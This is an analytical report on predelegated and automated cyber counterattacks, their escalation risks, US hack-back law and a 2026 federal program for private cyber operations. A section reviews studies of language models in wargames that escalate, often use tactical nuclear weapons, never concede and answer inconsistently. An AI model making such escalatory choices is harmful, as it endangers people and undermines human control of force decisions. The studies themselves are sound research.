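Some of the tests are easier for a machine to meet. It can try blocking first, confirm within seconds that the wiping is continuing, and record both facts. It can also release the attacker's program as soon as the attack stops, which helps keep a countermeasure temporary. The plea of necessity is harder to automate, even though it requires no attribution. France insists that invoking it is a political decision, made case by case rather than systematically. Ministers could decide in advance which hospitals matter most, but on the French view someone would still have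 to invoke the plea during the attack.

Haataja, less categorical than Stroppa, argues that international law mainly regulates an operation's effects and does not prohibit autonomy as such. If a state builds a tool for one operation against a system it has studied, it knows roughly what the tool will do and can design it to stay within the law. An automatic hack-back is riskier because it has to assess an unfamiliar attacker and target on the spot. The same reasoning favors predelegation for a single operation over standing authority, whether a person or a machine acts.

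Haataja also notes that good intentions are no defense to a violation of sovereignty or an unlawful use of force. Haataja imagines a defensive system called Chaos, which traces an attack to another country and disrupts the computers behind it. If Chaos behaves unpredictably and causes serious damage that its operators did not intend, their state is still responsible. An official who gives such a system standing authority therefore accepts responsibility for its mistakes before knowing what they will be. Haataja recommends rigorous testing and limits on how long and how far such a system can operate. These measures would reduce mistakes, but they would not identify the owner of a server the system was about to enter.

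## Do cyber counterattacks cause escalation?

Cyber counterattacks between states have seldom made a conflict much worse, and there is no public case of one starting a war. But in most known cases, people approved each operation and gave it a limited aim, and their governments wanted to avoid war. The record is weaker evidence of what would happen if commanders or machines struck back faster and more often under standing authority.

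### What counts as escalation

Researchers at RAND define escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants". *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) discusses this common definition. Intensity rises when a state that used to spy on a network starts deleting data there. Scope grows when the conflict reaches more targets or countries. Researchers worry most about a conflict moving from one domain to another, as when a state answers a cyber operation with an air strike.

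A state can escalate without knowing it, because the threshold only has to matter to one participant. Suppose the hospital's government disables the clinic's server. The escalation is deliberate if ministers do this to frighten the clinic's government. It is inadvertent if they mean to disable the server but don't realize that the clinic's government treats any foreign intrusion into a medical system as an attack. It is accidental if they cause an effect they never intended, for example because their tool spreads to the region's ambulance dispatch system. Standing authority mainly raises the risk of inadvertent and accidental escalation, because whoever grants it can't foresee how every government will react or what every server is used for.

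### How a predelegated response could make things worse

A state may break into an adversary's networks to learn what it is planning, but the same access would allow sabotage later. The victim can therefore mistake what the intruder considers a defensive precaution for preparation for an attack. The scholar Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines the danger in a crisis between the United States and China, when both governments would be especially likely to react. A unit with standing authority to enter attacking servers would leave traces in many countries, whose governments would have to guess its purpose.

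The unit may also blame the wrong attacker. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a crisis game in which one security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed activists, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players were willing to start retaliating anyway. Nick Carr, who ran a cybercrime intelligence team for almost four years, considers misattribution common, writing in a post that people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The players had heard from both companies, but under a rule that accepts one confident report as enough, the response might go out before the second report arrived.

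Cyber operations can damage systems they weren't aimed at. Russia aimed its 2017 NotPetya attack at Ukraine, but the program spread and damaged companies around the world. Even a precise operation can hit an unexpected party if several groups share a server. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, warns that destroying criminals' infrastructure could affect systems linked to a state. That state would see this as an attack by a foreign government.

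Leaders may not know what their own forces have done. Healey and Jervis point out that, because of secrecy, very few people know both which attacks a country has suffered and which it has carried out. In 2018 President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to conduct cyberattacks on Iran and Russia, and many senior officials could not have told whether later attacks from those countries were reprisals. A president who hears about an attack on an American network, but not about the automatic action that provoked it an hour earlier, will mistake retaliation for unprovoked aggression.

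Two automatic responses could also trigger each other without any minister knowing, even if both systems follow their rules. The hospital's country might have a system that deletes the attacker's program from the clinic's server. The clinic's country might have its own system, which detects a foreign government deleting files on a medical computer and disables the machine responsible. The first system then detects an attack by a state and responds more forcefully.

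A loop of attack and response dies out if each response is less severe than the act that provoked it, and escalates if each is more severe. If each response is *r* times as severe as the act before it, the severity after *n* responses is *r*ⁿ times the original. The tenth response is about a tenth as severe as the first attack if *r* = 0.8, and about six times as severe if *r* = 1.2. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) gives a reason to expect escalation between rivals: each side considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. So even two systems built to respond in exact proportion could escalate if each overestimated the harm to its own side.

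People can stop an escalation by waiting, calling the other side or choosing not to respond, but two machines in a loop of counterattacks could finish ten rounds before anyone intervened. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an extreme version, in which a state blinds an adversary's systems and triggers an automatic nuclear launch of the kind the Soviet Union prepared for. In ordinary cyber conflict, each response needs a way into a machine on the other side, so the exchange would soon stall unless both countries had prepared access beforehand or had tools that could find it within minutes. There is no well-documented case of such a loop between states.

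### Why cyber operations may calm a crisis

Borghard and Lonergan (2019) attribute the lack of escalation to the limits of cyber tools, which they call "imperfect tools of escalation". A state may not have access to the right system when a crisis breaks out. The tools' effects are uncertain and often small. Using a tool may reveal the software flaw it depends on, which the victim can then fix. Few military responses seem appropriate to an attack that has killed nobody.

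*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, a book by the same two scholars (both now publishing as Lonergan), goes further and argues that cyber operations can help end a crisis. A leader under pressure to respond can order a cyber operation instead of an air strike. This shows that the country has not given in, and the other side can ignore the operation or deny that it happened. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers. Iran did not respond to the cyber operation with violence.

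This argument is convincing for operations that a leader picks from a list, but it applies poorly to predelegated ones. Trump's cyber operation helped because it replaced an air strike, whereas a response under a standing rule happens before any leader has considered an air strike, so the leader could still order one afterward. Some of the limits Borghard and Lonergan describe are also just delays and shortages of access, which governments are trying to remove with better tools and faster approval.

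### Incidents, surveys and wargames

The largest body of evidence is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen built from public reports about rival states. Valeriano and Jensen analyzed an earlier version in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper. Between 2000 and 2016, 89 of 272 operations, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Fifty-four of those responses were minor, such as website defacements. Responses usually matched the severity of the original operation or fell below it.

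Of the 35 more serious cases, 25 were American active defense against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. These cases are the closest the dataset comes to predelegation, and they are reassuring about the approach the Americans preferred, which was to wait inside the adversary's networks, gather intelligence and then strike precisely. An officer or program responding within minutes would have to skip most of those steps.

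The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduces a later version of the dataset, with 433 incidents through 2020. Espionage accounts for 61% of them and serious damage to systems for only 10.7%. On a severity scale of one to ten, where ten means mass deaths, no incident rates above six. The dataset leaves out purely criminal attacks, so it would omit the hospital case if a ransomware gang was responsible. It also leaves out any incidents that states have kept secret.

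Healey and Jervis think that looking for a response to each attack misses the larger trend. They argue that a state that has suffered several intrusions may abandon restraint in general without retaliating for any one of them, so they measure escalation over decades. The US military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and attacks that once seemed shocking became routine. Part of that growth must reflect the spread of computers, but Healey and Jervis also find states taking more risks with old techniques. For example, Chinese hackers broke into both US presidential campaigns in 2008 and kept what they found private, while Russia published the emails it stole in 2016.

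They accept, however, that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force. A partial exception is Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building that it said housed hackers from Hamas, which is not a state. INDSR, a Taiwanese defense institute, calls this an imperfect example, and Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes at the time.

Survey experiments help explain the restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had the same effects, such as the destruction of a power plant, but used different means. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider infer that people see a clear line, or firebreak, between cyber conflict and physical war. Healey and Jervis worry that this reluctance could tempt an adversary to launch a large cyberattack.

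Jensen and Valeriano ran a bigger experiment for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), with 2,993 usable responses from the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose cyber responses. Only 5.5% of Israelis, 9.9% of Americans and 15.8% of Russians wanted to escalate. Among Americans, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens making one choice, and no opponent responded.

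Wargames come closer to a real exchange. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) ran experimental games between equally powerful rivals and found that players with cyber options escalated less, because they used those options in place of conventional force. Schneider had earlier reviewed games that US officials played between 2011 and 2016, and found players reluctant both to use cyberattacks before conventional strikes had begun and to retaliate for cyberattacks. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider suggests that a virtual attack may not provoke the gut reaction that a physical threat does. A program has no gut reaction to either kind of threat, so its restraint would depend entirely on its rules.

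*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the game most relevant to predelegation, in which 580 players managed a nuclear crisis. Some learned of a weakness in their own nuclear control network, some received a way into the other side's, and others had both or neither. The greater danger came from players who trusted their cyber weapon too much and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear about their own weakness did not push players into using nuclear weapons first, but those who feared losing control of their forces were drawn toward predelegating or automating the decision to launch. Predelegation can therefore result from cyber threats as well as cause escalation.

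### When the calming effect reverses

Healey and Jervis agree that cyber operations have worked as a pressure valve, but they think this depends on the political situation. When neither side wants a war, a cyber operation lets both avoid one. In an acute crisis, when war seems likely anyway, the same features of cyber operations encourage an early attack. Cyber weapons seem to work best by surprise, and they may stop working once the adversary prepares for war and fixes its software, so a leader who expects to fight soon has a reason to use them first. The attack is also easier to order because it seems bloodless and reversible. Healey and Jervis compare this pressure to the mobilization timetables that hurried governments into the First World War.

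The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyberattack would bring a lasting gain, because the victim would repair its systems and respond, perhaps with conventional force. This is a good reason not to launch one, but it protects against escalation only if leaders recognize it. Healey and Jervis argue that many officials believe striking first gives an advantage, whether or not it does.

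Healey and Snyder add that escalation also depends on what the rivals want. Rivals that only want to gain what they can from a permanent contest may keep their operations limited without any agreement, but if each wants dominance, both have much more to lose and take greater risks. They find that US officials increasingly use the language of dominance. They also doubt that rivals will learn where the limits are by exchanging attacks, as supporters of persistent engagement expect, because the rivals disagree about what the contest is. They write that one of the steepest falls in hostile activity followed American political pressure on China over commercial spying rather than a military counterattack.

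An automatic response rule would be the hardest kind to adapt to a change in political tensions. A rival that ignored an action in a quiet year might, during a crisis, see the same action as the start of a war, even though the rule and the code hadn't changed.

### Wargames played by language models

Since 2024, researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated conflicts. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games began with a cyberattack, others with an invasion or no incident. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a 2025 study of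 12 newer models. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes simple changes to Rivera's design that made the models escalate substantially less.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, first announcing an intention and then choosing an action that could differ from it. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

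Two features of Payne's games, time pressure and accidents, resemble the problems of automatic response. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the deadline games also had different scenarios. The program also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme action, and only that player knew it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, and in both it had chosen a very aggressive move that an accident then escalated to all-out war.

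The newest and largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced lower rates. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 40% expected from random answers, since two of the five options were nuclear. However, all five runs of the same question produced the same answer only 43% of the time. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

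These studies can't predict how governments would behave, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that models mirror states. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a US–China game and found that the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. None of these studies tests a defensive agent deciding whether to block a server or enter it, which is a narrower task with milder options. The models' inconsistency is the finding most likely to carry over to that task. If an official tested an agent once on the clinic's server and it chose to block, the official could not assume that it would do so again with the same facts, let alone under a deadline.

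### Would restraint survive faster responses?

The incident data cover too few responses to rule out a small risk in each. If every counterattack had a 1% chance of causing a serious military crisis, there would still be about a 41% chance of seeing no crisis after 89 responses, the number in Valeriano and Jensen's data. A thousand responses with the same risk would cause about ten crises. Most automatic responses would probably be milder than the operations in the dataset, so the real risk may be much lower. But a hundred agents following one faulty rule could make the same mistake in several countries on one night, which is less likely when officers decide separately.

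Speed also affects the risk of escalation. In the known cases, governments usually had days or months to decide whether to respond to an intrusion, and the dataset records no cyber response about two-thirds of the time. The delay itself may explain some of that restraint, because it gave officials time to establish who was responsible, calm down or move on to other business. Predelegation is meant to remove the delay, and nobody has measured how much of the restraint would be lost as a result.

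The existing data also come mostly from routine rivalry. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* cautions that nobody has experience of major cyber operations in a crisis between nuclear-armed equals, and that existing research gives no basis for confidence about what would happen in one. Experiments provide some of the missing evidence, but their players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

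The conflicts of 2026 do not fill this gap either. In Venezuela and Iran, Cyber Command was supporting attacks that American leaders had already chosen, so neither case shows a cyberattack causing or preventing a war. Cyber Command's early role against Iran does fit Healey and Jervis's expectation that states will use cyber operations early once they expect to fight. Other governments have presumably noticed, so if their communications fail during a dispute with the United States, they now have more reason to suspect that airstrikes will follow and to act before finding out whether an American officer was only stopping a cyberattack on a hospital.

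## May a private company hack back under US law, and should it?

US law does not allow a private company to hack back, even while under attack. A company may defend its own network, deceive intruders there, and ask courts or other companies to cut off an attacker's infrastructure. Bills to allow more have died or stalled in Congress, although a presidential memorandum of August 2026 ordered a supervised program for vetted companies. The strongest arguments for private action concern the skill and speed of specialist security companies, and they give little support to letting every victim strike back.

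### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The Act also makes it a crime to damage a computer without authorization, either by deliberately sending it harmful code or by breaking in and causing damage. It defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so even deleting the attacker's own program would probably count.

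The act covers foreign computers if their use affects US commerce or communication. If the hospital were American, a server sending it destructive commands from abroad would almost certainly qualify. An employee who broke into the clinic's server to look around could face up to a year in prison for a first offense, or up to five if the information was worth more than $5,000. Deliberately deleting files could bring up to ten years if it caused $5,000 in losses or interfered with anyone's medical care, which could well happen at a clinic. If the employee recklessly caused a death this way, the maximum would be life. The clinic could also sue for compensation.

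The act has no exception for self-defense. Guilt depends on whether people meant to gain access or do damage and whether they had permission, so a good motive does not make hacking back lawful. A defendant could ask a court to recognize an unwritten defense of necessity, but in a 2001 case about medical marijuana the Supreme Court left open whether federal courts may do so. In 2021 the Court narrowed the act by ruling that using an authorized account for an improper purpose does not in itself violate it. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that this helps a defender who never had permission to enter. The clinic's consent would help, because access with the owner's permission is authorized. Phoning the clinic may be the hospital's best legal option, if the hospital can find out whom to call.

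The act does exempt lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A hospital is not such an agency, but the August 2026 memorandum relies on the view that a company working for an agency can share its exemption. Hardy (2026) points out in *Missed the Marque* that no court has tested this view.

### What the 2015 act permits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own networks, share information about threats and use "defensive measures". The U.S. Code (2020) defines these as any measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. But the definition excludes measures that destroy other people's systems or data, make them unusable, substantially harm them or provide unauthorized access to them. The word "substantially" suggests that a measure may have minor side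 effects outside the company's network. The definition makes no such allowance for unauthorized access, so the hospital could not use the act to justify even a harmless look inside the clinic's server.

Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, returned on November 12, and lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap now keeps it in force until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul is holding up a long-term renewal by demanding that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber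 information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

On December 5, 2026, the act was in force but had six days left. If it lapses again, companies may share less information with the government and each other because they would lose its protections against lawsuits and disclosure, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Hacking back would remain illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which does not expire.

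### What companies can do today

The table shows how these laws apply to the usual measures. A sinkhole is a server the defender runs to receive traffic meant for a malicious domain.

| Measure | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking and honeypots | Lawful | The company acts on its own network. |
| Beacons | Lawful inside the network, disputed once a thief has taken the file | The code then runs on somebody else's computer. |
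| Sinkholes | Lawful if the defender has proper control of the domain | Infected machines make the connection themselves. Sending them commands would need further authority. |
| Civil court seizures | Lawful | A judge orders registries or hosting companies to act. |
| Takedowns by a hosting company or platform | Generally lawful | The company closes accounts or servers on its own system. |
| Entering, flooding or wiping an attacker's server | Unlawful | The defender has neither the owner's permission nor a government agency's exemption. |

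Lawyers disagree most about beacons. In *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), John Carlin, a lawyer at Paul Weiss, says beacons sit in a "grayer area". He thinks a beacon that causes damage looks like traditional hack back, but is unsure how to classify one that only reports its location. Software that records an intruder's keystrokes or screen on the intruder's own machine is riskier, because it may also break federal and state wiretap laws. Raghavan and colleagues warn that even research on criminals can be risky, because an investigator who uses a real victim's identity to enter a criminal forum could face a mandatory two-year sentence.

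Microsoft has used civil seizures against criminal networks since at least 2011. The company sues the operators, often without knowing their names, and asks the court for an emergency order. In its 2020 case against TrickBot, it relied on copyright, trademark and electronic privacy law, among other grounds. In May 2025 it used the same approach against Lumma Stealer, a program that steals information, while the Justice Department seized related websites under a criminal warrant. The court directed registries, hosting companies and others in the United States to help shut down about 2,300 domains or transfer them to Microsoft, so nobody had to break into the criminals' computers.

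This method can be too slow. In *From Chaos to Capability*, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus note that the Lumma order came two days after Microsoft filed, and they estimate that the whole process took four or five days. Some attackers replace their domains in less than a day. A US court also has little power over a hosting company with no presence in the country. A seizure might later disrupt the gang behind the hospital attack, but it would not stop the wiping that night.

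Google's new disruption unit works in a similar way. *Is the Cyber Posse a good idea?* (DePeppe, 2026) describes its task as infiltrating, disrupting and dismantling criminals' infrastructure rather than just reporting on it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that the unit works within the law and does not hack back, although its task sounds like hacking back. During its court-authorized takedown of IPIDEA's domains, Google also shared its technical analysis with law enforcement and other companies. Google and Microsoft can remove criminals from their own email and cloud services. American companies run about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus. They can therefore disrupt a good deal of crime without entering anyone else's system, while a hospital has to ask them for help.

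### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), a bill led by Representative Tom Graves, would have changed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in two ways. It would have legalized beacons in stolen files as long as they did not destroy data, seriously impair the attacker's computer or deliberately open a way into it. It would also have given victims of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" a defense against prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing intrusion or study the attacker's methods. This defense came with several safeguards:

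- The bill's findings called for qualified defenders and "a high degree of confidence in attribution". Its operative sections set no standard of proof and did not define who was qualified.
- The defender had to notify an FBI task force of the target and the plan for protecting third parties, then wait for an acknowledgment. The FBI did not have to approve the plan, although a two-year pilot offered voluntary review.
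- The defense did not cover deliberate destruction of other people's data, reckless injury or financial loss, or threats to public health or safety.
- Defenders could not deliberately gain intrusive access to an "intermediary computer", the bill's term for a third-party system. Only limited reconnaissance was allowed.
- Americans whom a defender targeted could still sue. The bill did not mention foreign owners in that provision.
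- The defense would have expired after two years.

The clinic's server is an intermediary computer, so the bill would not have protected hospital staff who knowingly broke into it. But the restriction applied only to intentional access, so staff who honestly believed the server belonged to the attacker might still have had a defense. A defender who traced the owner could therefore have had less protection than one who acted without checking.

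Parker (2022), in *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work*, found the bill too open-ended and argued that federal law enforcement should approve each operation. Requiring approval would fix the weak notice requirement, but it would also lose much of the speed that makes hack back attractive. The bill followed a similar one from 2017, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* page lists it as dead, with no progress after its referral to a House subcommittee in June 2019.

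### Letters of marque

Letters of marque were government commissions that allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. The Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them, but the United States has issued hardly any since the War of 1812. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025), which would revive them for use against cybercriminals.

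The Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, a bill introduced by Rep. David Schweikert, would let the president commission private individuals and companies to use "all means reasonably necessary" to seize people and property outside the United States. The president would decide who was a member or accomplice of a criminal enterprise responsible for aggression against the country, and the bill's definition of a criminal enterprise includes foreign governments. The president would also set the amount of the security bond required for each commission. Schweikert's office promises limited commissions under federal oversight (*Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act*, 2025). However, the bill has no standard of attribution, no duty to notify anyone before an operation and no rule on harm to third parties. The president could add these to the instructions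 for each commission but would not have to. Because the bill authorizes seizing people and property, it is also unclear whether it would cover disabling a hijacked server.

Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that Congress had taken no action on it. In July, Senator Mike Lee introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, with a House version by Representative Tim Burchett. Lee's office presents the bill in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) as a way to raid cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. According to Hardy, participants would split the profits with the federal government. By September, Hardy described the bill as going nowhere.

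### Do private companies have something the police lack?

Supporters of private action often first cite the shortage of police. The findings of the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act cite only 165 federal computer fraud prosecutions in 2017. Schweikert's office cites more than 859,000 internet crime complaints to the FBI in 2024, with losses of $16 billion. Tom Uren, whose *Lawfare* article Hardy discusses, argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups, while the National Security Agency and Cyber Command have other priorities.

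The shortage is real, but it doesn't by itself justify hacking by victims. The FBI's totals include many scams that disabling a server would not have prevented. Companies can also add capacity by supplying evidence and bringing civil cases, as Microsoft does. Cybersecurity leaders warned Bloomberg Government that uncoordinated hacking could disrupt ongoing investigations. Drew Bagley of CrowdStrike, which sells active defense services, opposes "unfettered hacking back" but wants companies to make active defense as widespread as possible.

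A related argument is that private companies know the attackers best. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, reporting on a roundtable of 30 experts at Dartmouth, point out that security companies monitor many customers' networks and can act quickly on an attacker's mistake. Government agencies may be slow to hear about the mistake, authorize a response and carry it out. In one case, a criminal downloaded a free trial of security software made by Huntress, and the software reported the criminal's suspicious activity to the company. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus want to use this kind of knowledge in a federal pilot program against foreign cryptocurrency scammers and ransomware groups. Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that the United States needs to work closely with private companies to match China.

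Most victims lack this knowledge. A hospital facing its first serious attack may know only the server's address, and even an expert who recognizes the gang may not know that a clinic uses the same machine. Huntress also learned about the criminal through its own product, without breaking into anything. The argument therefore supports sharing information with the government, or hiring specialists, more than it supports a general right to hack back.

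Large technology companies have their own reason to object, because offensive operations exploit flaws in their products, which DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus think could undermine customers' trust. Deibert (2026), in *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare*, adds that contractors would have an incentive to hoard newly discovered flaws rather than report them, leaving everyone who uses the product exposed. Government agencies hoard flaws too, but they have a formal process for weighing secrecy against public safety. Deibert doubts that this process could work if private companies held the stockpile.

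### Mistakes, bystanders and vigilantes

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls hack back "an incredibly dumb idea" in *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026). His practical objection is that the computer that appears to be attacking may be another victim, controlled from somewhere else. Supporters reply that skilled companies can reach high confidence, and that stopping a server does not require knowing who is behind it. That is true of the hospital attack, but the staff can know where the commands come from without knowing whose server it is or what else depends on it.

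A defender who correctly identifies the attacker can still harm third parties. Attackers often rent space in a data center alongside legitimate customers. Raghavan and colleagues warn that action against one virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, may affect the hardware and everyone using it. Court-approved operations also carry this risk, and Microsoft's 2013 takedown of the Citadel network drew criticism for it.

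Some proposals would deal with such harm through lawsuits or bonds, which would give companies a reason to be careful. But these help only if the victim finds out who caused the damage, and the clinic might blame the original attacker for its lost records. Even if it learned the truth, it might have to sue in an American court, and compensation would not bring the records back.

Schneier also objects on principle that people accused of a crime have a right to a trial, and a company that attacks them punishes them without one. This argument is strong against revenge, such as wiping a gang's computers a week after a theft. It is weaker against stopping an attack in progress, which is not punishment.

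DePeppe, a lawyer who advised US Army cyber units, responds to the charge of vigilantism by citing Wyatt Earp, the frontier lawman who led a posse under federal authority. He wants a licensing system for private operators that defines scope, rules of engagement, oversight and accountability. A license would establish who had permitted an operation, but how well the system worked would depend on how closely the government supervised the companies. Deibert is pessimistic about that supervision. Military commanders must notify Congress of certain operations, but company executives have no such duty and may treat oversight as a cost to minimize. Contracts could require them to report, as long as officials enforced the requirement. Lee proposes paying operators a share of what they seize, but this would reward them for choosing rich targets over dangerous ones.

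### Retaliation and foreign law

A company that hacks back may provoke a worse attack. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking group, the hackers flooded them with traffic and gave up only when they realized they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues use this case to warn that private companies lack the FBI's power to deter retaliation. The damage could be severe. DePeppe describes an attack on Stryker, an American medical device maker, in which the Iran-linked group Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 devices.

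Supporters could reply that attackers already hit companies that have done nothing to provoke them, and that a well-defended specialist would bear the risk. But the attacker might not know whom the specialist was working for, or might retaliate against the client because it is easier to attack. A hospital that is already losing its computers is poorly equipped for a longer conflict.

Finally, Congress cannot exempt companies from other countries' criminal laws. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act called for defenders to take "extreme caution" not to break the laws of the country where the attacker's computer might be. Many countries have laws against unauthorized access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers foreign computers, so the United States would have little basis to object if other countries' laws did the same. Deibert describes how US prosecutors charged three people who took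 part in operations by DarkMatter, a company in the United Arab Emirates that reportedly targeted US citizens and officials. They were accused of conspiring to break US computer fraud and export control laws and accepted deferred prosecution agreements.

A US license to hack back could work abroad if the government negotiated agreements with the countries where companies would operate. Allies might agree, but the countries that shelter ransomware gangs probably would not. Companies might accept the risk of prosecution in Russia, since their employees could avoid traveling there. The risk would be harder to accept if the hacked computer belonged to a clinic in an allied country, which could ask the United States to extradite the employees.

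## How does the 2026 US program for private cyber operations work?

The program allows vetted American companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf, but only after federal officials approve each operation in writing. It does not let a company strike back on its own when attacked. President Trump ordered the program on August 12, 2026. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced a participating company or an operation.

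### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

The administration's plans for private companies became public before it explained how they would work. In December 2025, Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* described a draft strategy that would enlist businesses against criminal and state-sponsored hackers. In the final strategy of March 6, 2026, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks" (quoted in Paul Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*).

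The law firm WilmerHale's alert *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) describes speculation before the release that companies might be allowed to hack back. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross rejected that reading. According to a summary of Nextgov/FCW's *National cyber director doesn't envision industry doing offensive hacking*, the government wanted companies to supply threat intelligence, share information and help with defensive responses, while agencies such as the FBI and Cyber Command kept their own authority for offensive operations. Contractors were keen to bid for work, but Defense One (2026) reported in April that they still had questions about where defense ended and offense began.

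Under the August memorandum, companies would carry out intrusions themselves, which goes further than Cairncross described. The memorandum still rules out independent hack back. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expects the participants to be defense and intelligence contractors and small offensive hacking firms rather than companies that have suffered an attack. The program covers only criminal groups, a narrower range of targets than in the March strategy, which referred to "sophisticated military, intelligence, and criminal adversaries" (quoted in Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026, *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*).

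### One operation from start to finish

Suppose that the hospital is American and that a foreign ransomware gang attacked it. The program belongs to the National Coordination Center, part of a homeland security task force that Trump set up through an immigration order in January 2025. Two executive directors run the program, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), an operation against the gang would go through these steps:

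1. **Vetting and contract.** A security company shows that it has the skills, a record of successful cyber operations, secure facilities and reliable staff. It then signs a contract with one of the two departments, and officials review its participation at least once a year.
2. **Threat information.** The hospital may agree to give the company information that it collected in its normal business, such as the address of the clinic's server. Federal, state and local agencies may also point out threats. The company must disclose all these agreements to the center.
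3. **Proposal.** The company uses a standard template to identify the target and propose an operation. The memorandum calls the result an operations package.
4. **Deconfliction.** Officials check the package against the work of law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the State, Treasury and Defense departments, so that the company does not ruin an investigation or expose a spy's access. If the operation targets an American or raises constitutional or international law issues, the Justice Department reviews it and officials must obtain any necessary authorization, such as a warrant.
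5. **Approval.** The directors coordinate with each other, review the package, and give the company written approval and directions.
6. **Action.** The company carries out the operation on behalf of the government and under its supervision.
7. **Reporting.** The company tells the center what it did and what it learned about the criminals.

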